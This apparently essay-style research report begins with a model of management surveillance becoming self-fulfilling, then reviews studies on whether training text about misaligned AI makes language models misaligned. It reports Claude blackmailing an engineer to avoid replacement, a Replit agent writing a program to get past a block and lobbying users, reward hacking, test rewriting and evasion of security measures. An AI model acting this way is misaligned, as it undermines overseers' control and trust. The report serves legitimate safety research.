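Now suppose each period of watching turns a fifth of the remaining willing workers into people who shirk when they can. The willing share falls from 80 percent to 64, then to about 51, and keeps falling.

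| Periods of watching so far | Share who would shirk (p) | Cost per worker without watching | Cost per worker with watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 5.9 | 3.8 |

After two periods, watching has become the correct choice. After three, p is almost exactly the value the manager learned at business school. He may well feel he was right, although the firm now pays nearly twice as much per worker as it would have if he had trusted people from the start. If he stopped watching now, his workers would shirk, so stopping wouldn't help him, at least in the short run.

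If watching does not convert anyone, p stays at 0.2 forever. The manager wastes 2.6 per worker every period, and his belief never comes true. Like the employer who searches bags, he may never find out that he is wrong. A false belief can therefore last for years and do a lot of damage without being self-fulfilling.

Staff turnover can also stop the loop. Suppose watching converts only 5 percent of the willing workers per period, and the firm replaces 15 percent of its staff each period with recruits who are as willing as the original workers were. Then p rises but levels off at about 0.38, below the point where watching is worthwhile. The loop is therefore less likely in a call centre that replaces most of its staff every year than in an office where people stay for decades.

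The experiments provide much better evidence for some of these numbers than for others. A firm could estimate the 10 and the 3 from its own accounts. Nagin and colleagues' results make it plausible that p is well above zero and well below one, but p will vary with how a firm pays and treats its staff. The manager's estimate of 60 percent is invented. People tend to overestimate how selfish others are, but none of the experiments above measured what managers learn to expect from their workers.

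Researchers have studied the goodwill loss, set at 2 here, more than the other quantities in the example. Falk and Kosfeld's results suggest that it can be large, and the replications suggest that it is often smaller. Its size doesn't change the answer very much. If workers didn't mind being watched, watching would be worthwhile when p was above 0.3. If each willing worker withdrew goodwill worth 5 instead of 2, it would be worthwhile when p was above 0.53. At the true p of 0.2, the manager should not watch in either case.

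The loop depends on the conversion rate of one-fifth, which has the weakest evidence. Falk and Kosfeld's agents made their choices in a single session, so the experiment could show a loss of goodwill but not a lasting change. Thiel and colleagues found that people cheated more under surveillance, but did not test whether they remained more dishonest after it ended. The Haifa parents kept up their bad habit for at least four weeks, but they may only have learned that the centres were lenient. Estimating the rate would require watching some randomly chosen workers for several months, stopping, and then comparing them with colleagues whom nobody had watched.

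A manager can find out p more easily by not watching a few of his workers. If he has 100 workers and leaves ten of them unwatched for one period at the start, he saves 26 if the true p is 0.2, and loses only 22 if what he learned in business school was right. But he has to do this early. If he first watches everyone for two periods, about half of the ten will shirk when he stops, and he will conclude that he needs to watch them. He would then have to try it with new recruits, whom he has not yet had time to change.

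## Why might text about misaligned AI make AI systems misaligned?

A manager's opinion of his workers is only one of many influences on them, but a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns mostly from text that its developers choose. Some of that text describes AI systems that lie to people, resist shutdown or try to take over the world. Such systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers and users did not intend.

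Some researchers worry that text about misaligned AI helps to make AI systems misaligned. In tests with fictional scenarios, earlier versions of Anthropic's Claude blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In May 2026, Anthropic blamed this behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself (Euronews, 2026).

### From predicting text to playing an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers adjust the model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of books, websites and computer code. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model can't do this well without representing what people in the text want. In their example, Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, not knowing he wants the same job. When a Claude model that had only been pretrained continued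 the story, it had David write a lukewarm reference.

Midtraining continues the process on a smaller, selected set of text. In post-training, developers give the model conversations between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the replies they like. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think this stage mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the model can already portray.

One of the first things the model learns about the Assistant is that it is an AI. It may then infer the rest of the character from how its training text describes AIs, and many of the famous ones are villains, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In one test, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have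 rewarded that goal. But the sentence already implied a secret goal, so the test is better evidence of where the model gets its ideas about villainous AIs than of its own goals.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this starting point the model's "alignment prior". It is the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours the model draws from when someone tells it to act as a particular character, such as an AI assistant.

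### From statements to behaviour

A model that has learned the sentence "AI assistants deceive people" might only be able to repeat it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) used harmless statements to test whether learning them can also change what a model does. They trained models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. The descriptions said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes it, but they included no examples of Pangolin's answers. When asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather, models sometimes answered in German, although the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German.

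This worked only if the training text worded each description in many different ways. Stories about rogue AI probably meet that condition, since writers have been telling them in different ways for decades.

A description of an AI can also affect what a model learns later. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o took on a chatbot's behaviour more readily in later training if it had already learned a description of that chatbot. So a story about a deceptive AI might have no effect by itself, but might make a model learn deception more readily if later training happens to reward it.

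### Turner's argument

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the worry its name, "self-fulfilling misalignment". Writing under a pen name, TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, argued that a powerful model becomes more likely to adopt bad goals if it learns to predict blog posts saying that powerful models will have them. The same text might also help it get around security measures. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale, and then persuade a major company to try the best ones. His proposals include:

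- filtering text about misaligned AI out of the training data;
- adding text about well-behaved AI, or giving it more weight;
- labelling stories as good or bad, so that the model learns which ones not to imitate;
- giving the assistant an identity of its own, with fewer links to the AIs of fiction.

Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that Turner still called the effect "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that AI systems misbehave in ways that closely match earlier predictions on the internet. The match alone doesn't show whether the predictions were right, researchers look only for the misbehaviour they expect, or the predictions helped to cause the misbehaviour. Felin and Foss would presumably favour the first explanation, since they argued that theories affect reality when they are true.

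### How models differ from students

Ghoshal and Turner make similar arguments that when a text describes how a certain kind of agent behaves, learners come to expect that behaviour, and it becomes more common. Marks and colleagues compare AI models with children, who imitate real and fictional role models. This report infers the comparison with business students from these sources, except where it credits a point to one of them.

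A student who hears that managers cheat when it pays can treat this as a simplification, reject it, or use it to decide whom to distrust. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict text whether it is true, false or fictional, but the model doesn't have to imitate everything it can predict. It may learn that AIs in films are murderous without learning that AI assistants are. Berglund and colleagues found that when two sources gave conflicting information about a chatbot, models came to repeat what the more reliable source said, but the study didn't test how the models behaved.

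Students who expect bad behaviour from others also need a motive to behave badly themselves. In the earlier example of 100 players, those who expected others to defect did so themselves because they did not want to be exploited. A model needs no such motive, because it writes the assistant's reply by predicting what the assistant would say. If it predicts that the assistant would lie, the reply it writes will be a lie. This is probably the best reason to take the worry more seriously for models than for students.

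The text must also seem to be about the learner. Berglund and colleagues imagine Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. A business student can assume that agency theory is about other people. A model can less easily treat text about AI as being about something else, because post-training teaches it that it is an AI assistant.

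Most of the famous stories about AI were written before capable AI assistants existed, whereas opportunists were around long before anyone taught economics. So the first assistants had little except fiction and speculation to draw on. Newer models also learn from conversations with earlier assistants, which were mostly helpful, so the influence of fiction may fade. But the training text can also include warnings about real systems. According to Transformer, Anthropic found that a version of Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's published experiments, and had to correct this before release.

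The effect of teaching is much easier to study in models than in students. People choose whether to study economics, so it is hard to tell whether the teaching changed them or they were already different. Developers control a model's training text and can train several models that differ only in what they learn about AI, as Tice and colleagues did.

### Can post-training override the text?

The forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems turn against people. Some readers complained that such stories could cause what they describe. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude 4 mostly behaved like the helpful assistant its developers wanted, not like the Terminator. It even seemed to share their interest in animal rights, which is uncommon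 in internet text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* lends some support, since the effects of text about misaligned AI mostly disappeared after the company trained its model to reason.

But post-training can fail to cover some situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame such a gap for the blackmail. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the blackmail tests the model acted on its own and used software tools. They think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations it learned from science fiction.

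An invented case shows how those expectations could survive a good deal of training. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose that after pretraining, a model gives 20 percent weight to a treacherous character, which would commit blackmail in 60 percent of tests, and 80 percent to an honest one, which never would. In ordinary chats, the treacherous character gives the reply developers want 99 percent as often as the honest one, because it behaves well until it has something to gain. In tempting situations, it gives that reply only half as often as the honest one. Each good reply therefore multiplies the odds that the Assistant is the treacherous character by 0.99 in a chat and by 0.5 in a tempting situation.

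| Post-training | Weight on treacherous character | Chance of blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 12% |
| 100 ordinary chats | 8.4% | 5% |
| 10 tempting situations | 0.02% | 0.01% |

The developers would need about 690 chats to learn as much as they could from ten tempting situations. If the treacherous character could pretend perfectly, no number of chats would help. Williamson saw the same problem with opportunists, who are hard to identify in advance. Real training is more complicated than this calculation, but the AI Futures Project and Turner could both be right, each about different situations.

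Even training that covers the right situations may not remove the problem. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans said that a corrected model can seem aligned in ordinary tests but misbehave again in contexts like the one where it learned to misbehave. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has a different concern, that future models may come to see themselves as superhuman AIs, and the text about those is much darker than the text about chatbots.

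### Would training rewards cause misalignment anyway?

Developers increasingly train models on difficult tasks and reward them for succeeding. The AI Futures Project expects this to produce systems that seek success and power, whatever stories they have learned. It cites an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited an important file after the company had told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to edit the file for it. Stories about evil AI aren't needed to explain this behavior, because a system rewarded only for finishing tasks can learn to treat restrictions as obstacles. In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one commenter argued more generally that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power.

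A model could also learn self-preservation from stories about people. Turner cites research that traced a model's stated wish to keep operating back to its training text. The most influential passage was a script about HAL 9000, but Bronson Schoen, replying to Turner, pointed out that the next was about an exhausted man facing a snake. Removing every story about AI would still leave many about people trying to stay alive.

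Kutasov and colleagues concluded that rewards probably had not caused Claude's blackmail, partly because the model became better aligned during the stage of training that used rewards. Their conclusion applies to one kind of misbehaviour in one family of models. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of a model's behaviour its character explains. If rewards create aims outside that character, better stories may not change those aims.

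Text can also influence what models learn from rewards. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned from rewards to cheat on tasks became misaligned in other ways too. This did not happen when additional training text had broken the association between cheating and bad character.

### What would filtering remove?

Filtering out text about misaligned AI would also remove useful knowledge. In the discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a commenter, Jozdien, argued that this text contains most of what people have written about which AI actions are good or bad. A model without it might cheat less often at first, but if it did cheat, it would be less likely to recognise the problem and correct itself. The researchers replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering. They worried that a filtered model would be worse at safety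 research and at advising policymakers about the risks of AI.

They prefer to add good examples. Many of their documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action, sees why it is tempting, and decides against it. A model can learn about deception from such a document without also learning that AIs are deceptive. This resembles teaching business students about opportunism with the example of a supplier who could have cheated but kept his word.

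Some commenters thought filtering was pointless because a capable AI would discover deception for itself. Turner replied that he doesn't mind if a model knows that deception exists, as long as it doesn't train repeatedly on claims that AIs deceive. The case for filtering out details of security measures is stronger. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that a model without those details would have to work out for itself how to evade the measures, and would be more likely to make mistakes that people could catch. Developers could therefore keep general discussions of misalignment and remove instructions for avoiding detection.

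### Should people stop publishing warnings?

If warnings affect models, developers can change the training data without asking anyone to stop writing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, asked Turner to make this clear because he expected people to use the argument to ridicule anyone worried about AI. Turner added a notice saying that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions, and that their silence would make little difference among trillions of words of training text. The AI Futures Project adds that good stories should be able to improve models if bad ones can make them worse.

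People also need warnings to find and fix faults. Martin Randall, another commenter, argued that if ordinary human writing can make AI misaligned, developers have to discuss the danger to know not to train on all of it. Silence would be better only if the warnings were the only dangerous part of the text, but fiction about misaligned AI, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), already exists.

This separation is harder to achieve in economics. Williamson wanted to warn honest people about opportunists, but Ghoshal feared that the warning would corrupt those same people. Warnings about AI are mainly for developers, officials and the public, and a company can read them without training its AI on them, but it has to choose to leave them out. Turner conceded that if the effect is strong and most developers ignore it, publishing the warnings will do some harm.

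## What have experiments on AI training text found?

Training a model on text about how AI systems behave can change its behavior, at least in tests that resemble the text. In more realistic tests, researchers have found smaller effects, no effect, or occasionally the opposite of what they expected. A small amount of later training can also outweigh the effect of the text.

### Four models trained on different text about AI

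Tice and colleagues trained four language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for a modern model. Each was pretrained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by another 50 billion in midtraining. One model got ordinary text, and another got the same text with most mentions of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a tempting choice. The AI gives in in one model's documents and resists in the other's.

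Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The researchers had generated thousands of documents about the situation in each of 2,671 "linked" questions. They generated none for the other 1,503, the "held-out" questions, which they based on an AI safety textbook.

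The table shows the share of misaligned choices. It includes two further models trained on the invented documents only at the end, in an extra 1 billion tokens of training. After post-training, the models were also told that they were an AI assistant.

| Text about AI | Linked questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before post-training | Linked questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
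|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

Text about well-behaved AI made a large difference even on the held-out questions. When the model got text about misaligned AI throughout training, its misaligned choices rose by only 6 points on the linked questions and did not rise on the held-out ones.

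That 6-point rise is hard to interpret because a model that guesses will score 50 percent. A model that picks the aligned answer whenever it understands the question, and guesses otherwise, would have to guess on 90 percent of the questions to score 45 percent. Tice and colleagues presented the answers in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option also scores 50 percent. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency to choose by position. The rise from 45 to 51 percent may therefore mean only that the model that scored 51 percent guessed more. But guessing can't explain scores of 74 and 68 percent, so the model that got text about misaligned AI at the end is better evidence that such text can do harm.

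After post-training, the model that had seen text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to correct if it has already learned what bad behaviour looks like. But the model that saw this kind of text at the end of pretraining still did worse than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

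The ordinary model may also be a weak baseline. OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size trained without any of these documents, made misaligned choices on 13 percent of the linked questions and 8 percent of the held-out ones. It did about as well as the model that got text about aligned AI throughout training. OLMo 2 is more capable in general, so better ordinary training may achieve much of what the documents did.

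### What the questions and the filter leave open

To check their questions, Tice and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. It picked the misaligned answer less than 1 percent of the time when they told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when they told it to answer as a misaligned AI would. The questions therefore have obvious answers. They are a reasonable way to find out what kind of character a small model expects an AI to be, but a poor way to find out what a capable model would do over a long task in which it had something to gain.

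The held-out questions are also fairly similar to the linked ones. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same format, and both cover dangers such as deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues also tried text that was less like the questions, including classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a kindly AI. These stories worked much less well, and Tice and colleagues think the original documents may have done better mainly because they resembled the test.

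Removing text about AI lowered misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent. This result bears most directly on Turner's worry, because it concerns text that people really wrote. But Tice and colleagues used a keyword filter designed to miss as little as possible, and it flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common triggers. The filter also caught a news report on military ethics that mentioned a mine-detecting robot, and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. Tice and colleagues then repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the total the same. The model may have improved because it no longer learned from stories about evil AI, or because the filtering and repetition changed the training text in other ways.

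The benefits of aligned text survived much further training on harmless material, mostly multiple-choice questions and computer code, but they did not reliably protect the models against harmful material. When Tice and colleagues trained the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became misaligned in unrelated conversations too. The model that had learned about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

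### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment using Tice and colleagues' documents on a model the size of o4-mini, a small commercial reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about misaligned AI. A third copy got neither. They then trained all three to reason by rewarding them for solving math and coding problems. They left out safety training so that it would not obscure the documents' effect.

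The three models ranked as expected on Tice and colleagues' questions, with the one trained on aligned text doing best and the one trained on misaligned text doing worst. Compared with the original study, the differences between models were smaller and all three chose the aligned answer much more often.

The order did not hold in seven tests based on chats or written scenarios. In most, the model trained on aligned text and the one trained on misaligned text scored about the same. In a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the model trained on misaligned text did better. On every test, both models did at least as well as the one that got no documents. Korbak and colleagues suspect that either kind of document may make alignment more prominent to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

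The researchers also tested the models on longer tasks, in which the models could secretly break rules or cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. The model trained on aligned text was the best at refusing to falsify logs but the worst on a test that involved checking long documents. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

### Why the two studies disagree

The type of test explains part of the disagreement. OpenAI's three models differed on the multiple-choice questions but not consistently on the chats and tasks. The same models took all the tests, so neither their size nor their training can explain why the results varied by test. Tice and colleagues couldn't have found this, because their models were too small for realistic tasks. A model's behavior can also depend on the setting. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites experiments at Anthropic in which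 standard training made a model safe in chats, but it still misbehaved when acting on its own.

OpenAI's researchers also found smaller gaps on the multiple-choice questions, which the type of test can't explain. They wonder whether 340 million tokens were too few. However, Tice and colleagues got their largest effects before post-training with only about 500 million tokens of documents at the end of training. The amount might still matter relative to the rest of a model's training data, and OpenAI's model had probably trained on far more.

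The timing of the documents in training doesn't explain the smaller gaps either. OpenAI added them late, when such documents had the largest immediate effect in the smaller models. The effect of late text might fade faster, but in Tice and colleagues' study, the model that got misaligned text at the end was still worse than the ordinary model after post-training.

The remaining possible explanations are the size of the model and the training that followed the documents. OpenAI's model was more capable and reasoned before it answered, while the smaller models replied with a single letter. OpenAI's model also learned from rewards, whereas Tice and colleagues' post-training used example conversations and pairs of better and worse replies. Neither team varied these factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

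Adding more text can make results worse, and some of the text's effect may have little to do with its subject. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), Kyle O'Brien, Tice, Korbak and others studied a related method, in which a made-up word marks certain training material as "quarantined" so that bad behaviour learned from it spreads less. Misalignment fell as they increased the midtraining text to 300 million tokens, then rose again as they added more. Text about safety worked best, but text about baking also helped. To test whether the subject matters, researchers should therefore compare models with one that got the same amount of unrelated text. OpenAI's comparison model did not get an equal amount of unrelated text.

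### Documents about a Claude that cheats

Researchers at Anthropic had tested a similar idea a year earlier. In the January 2025 post *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues asked whether training a model on descriptions of reward hacking is enough to teach it to reward hack. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might rewrite the test so that any program passes.

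They generated one set of documents claiming that Claude often does this and another claiming that it never does. Neither set included examples of Claude doing it. This experiment is closer to Ghoshal's charge than most of the others, because students of agency theory are also told what managers are like without seeing one cheat.

In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after training on the first set, and fell to 3.5 percent after training on the second. Claude Haiku, a smaller commercial model, changed in much the same way, but one of the other models did not cheat more after learning that Claude cheats. The measure was also rather loose, since a model that wasn't cheating could be counted as doing so for describing a painting in pretentious language.

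The models' written reasoning changed more clearly. The largest model reasoned about how to get a high reward in 7.3 percent of its answers, up from 0.5 percent. Attempts to rewrite a test remained very rare. The Haiku model that had learned that Claude cheats tried this on 0.09 percent of coding problems, compared with 0.02 percent for an otherwise similar model.

Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, including deception and tampering with tests. Some small increases in milder reward hacking remained, though several could be due to chance. But one experiment suggests that the documents can have a delayed effect. Hu and colleagues put models that had seemed almost free of reward-seeking after post-training in a situation that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat, but those that had earlier learned that Claude cheats reasoned about rewards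 considerably more than the others. This resembles the earlier finding that GPT-4o picked up a chatbot's behaviour more readily if it had already learned a description of that behaviour.

Hu and colleagues used 92 to 150 million tokens of text on a single subject, a far higher concentration than in ordinary web text. They presented the work as preliminary.

### Did stories cause the blackmail?

Anthropic has gone further than other laboratories in blaming a model's misconduct on portrayals of AI. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company blamed internet text for Claude's blackmail threats and said that its post-training at the time had made the problem neither worse nor better.

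In the test, according to Fortune (2025), the model learned that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair, and its only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that a model could complete this familiar story without having goals of its own.

Kutasov and colleagues tried to change the model's predictions about how AIs behave. They trained it on fictional stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, models that were better behaved after such training still behaved better after Anthropic trained them further with rewards.

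These results are good evidence that stories can improve a model, but weaker evidence that stories caused the problem, because good stories could correct bad behavior that had another cause. To test the cause directly, Anthropic would have to remove the stories about evil AI, train the model again and see whether it still resorted to blackmail. The closest experiment is Tice and colleagues' filtering, but it used a small model and a crude list of keywords. OpenAI's experiment counts somewhat against Anthropic's explanation. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI did worse on a blackmail test than the one trained on extra documents about aligned AI, but no worse than the one trained on neither.

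Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a test in which it could sabotage cancer research. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They take this as a sign that the model relies on general ideas about AI when it doesn't recognise itself as Claude. That seems plausible, but those ideas could come from many sources besides science fiction.

It is also unclear why fiction worked for Anthropic but did little for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models were larger, and many of its stories narrated the AI's reasons for acting well, whereas the AI in the rewritten novels was often a minor character. Reasons also mattered in Anthropic's other experiments. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on its own refusals in scenarios much like the tests, misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the refusals also discussed Claude's values, it fell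 to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas of their own, had the same effect.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 percent of tests, but Kutasov and colleagues report that every model from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward never did. Haiku 4.5's perfect score is not very informative, because it was trained on scenarios resembling the test. Later models' scores are more impressive because those models were not trained on such scenarios, but the stories were only one of several improvements made at the same time.

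The version of Claude 4 that imitated a deceptive AI from published experiments may not be the only such case. An Anthropic paper quoted in the blog post *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports evidence from some tests that earlier alignment papers had affected a model's behavior.

### How later training can override the text

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. Some models learned from documents about dispatchers who maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew. Others learned about dispatchers who follow a charter that gives work to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, regardless of price.

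The researchers next trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the approaches conflicted. Models that had learned about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and models that had learned about profit picked the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. Because the training examples were consistent with both approaches, this difference must have come from the documents.

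Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the opposite approach. The charter models now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the profit models picked the cheapest crew only 46 percent of the time. The size of the effect is less surprising given that the other 98 percent of the examples fitted either approach, so only these 164 indicated which one the trainers wanted. Similarly, in the earlier calculation about a treacherous character, developers learned more from a few tempting situations than from a hundred ordinary chats.

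The charter models still described and endorsed the charter in conversation after they had stopped following it. When Baines and colleagues trained another model with rewards instead of examples, it sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Asking such models about their values would therefore not reveal the change.

The documents also had a limited effect on rules the later examples did not cover. In the largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, they raised compliance with two such rules from 19 to 53 percent. The gain was smaller when the documents described those rules without showing a dispatcher applying them. This is discouraging because developers hope such documents will guide a model in situations they did not foresee.

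Baines and colleagues tested models of several sizes with up to a billion tokens of midtraining, and found that the examples used in later training usually mattered more than the amount of midtraining text. But they mostly ran each version once, in a simple invented world, and they expect that leading companies have better methods. Kutasov and colleagues' improvements lasted through training with rewards, but that training also aimed to make the model harmless. How long the documents' effects last may depend on whether later training encourages the same behavior.

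### Training models on economic self-interest

The profit-maximising dispatchers are an AI counterpart of business students who learn that managers pursue profit. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) went further and trained GPT-4o to act on the self-interest model itself. They calculated what a purely self-interested player would do in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, then trained a copy of GPT-4o on those choices and the reasoning behind them. They trained another copy to be a "moral" player, who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

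In simplified form, the moral player chooses the action with the highest value of

(1 − κ) × (own average payoff, given what others are likely to do) + κ × (own payoff if everyone did the same).

The self-interest model sets κ to zero. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, let p again be the chance that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is worth (1 − κ)3p + 3κ, and defecting is worth (1 − κ)(1 + 4p) + κ. The player therefore cooperates if

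2κ ≥ (1 − κ)(1 + p).

If p is 0.5, κ must be at least about 0.43. A player with κ at zero always defects.

Before this training, GPT-4o cooperated 97 percent of the time when it moved first in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn, compared with 30 percent for people. It did so even though it expected only about half of other players to do the same. Changing what it expects of others might therefore affect GPT-4o less than the people in the earlier example who cooperated only if they expected cooperation.

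After training, both copies acted more consistently with their assigned preferences, including outside the games. Lu and colleagues asked them about buying a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. The self-interested copy became less willing to buy one if family members would be on board, but the moral copy did not. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports similar success in training a model to have particular attitudes to financial risk.

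These experiments taught the models how to choose, so they can't show whether learning from economics textbooks makes a model selfish. Models can also play selfishly without such training. Lu and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models built for reasoning about science and code, hardly ever cooperated and predicted little cooperation from others. The models may have treated the games as problems with a correct answer, as Robert Frank suspected economists do.

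Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices for two competing firms. When the instructions nudged the models towards collusion, the original GPT-4o charged the most, close to what a monopolist would. The self-interested copy charged less, and the moral copy charged the least. When the instructions stressed competition, the self-interested copy charged the normal competitive price, while the original still charged slightly more.
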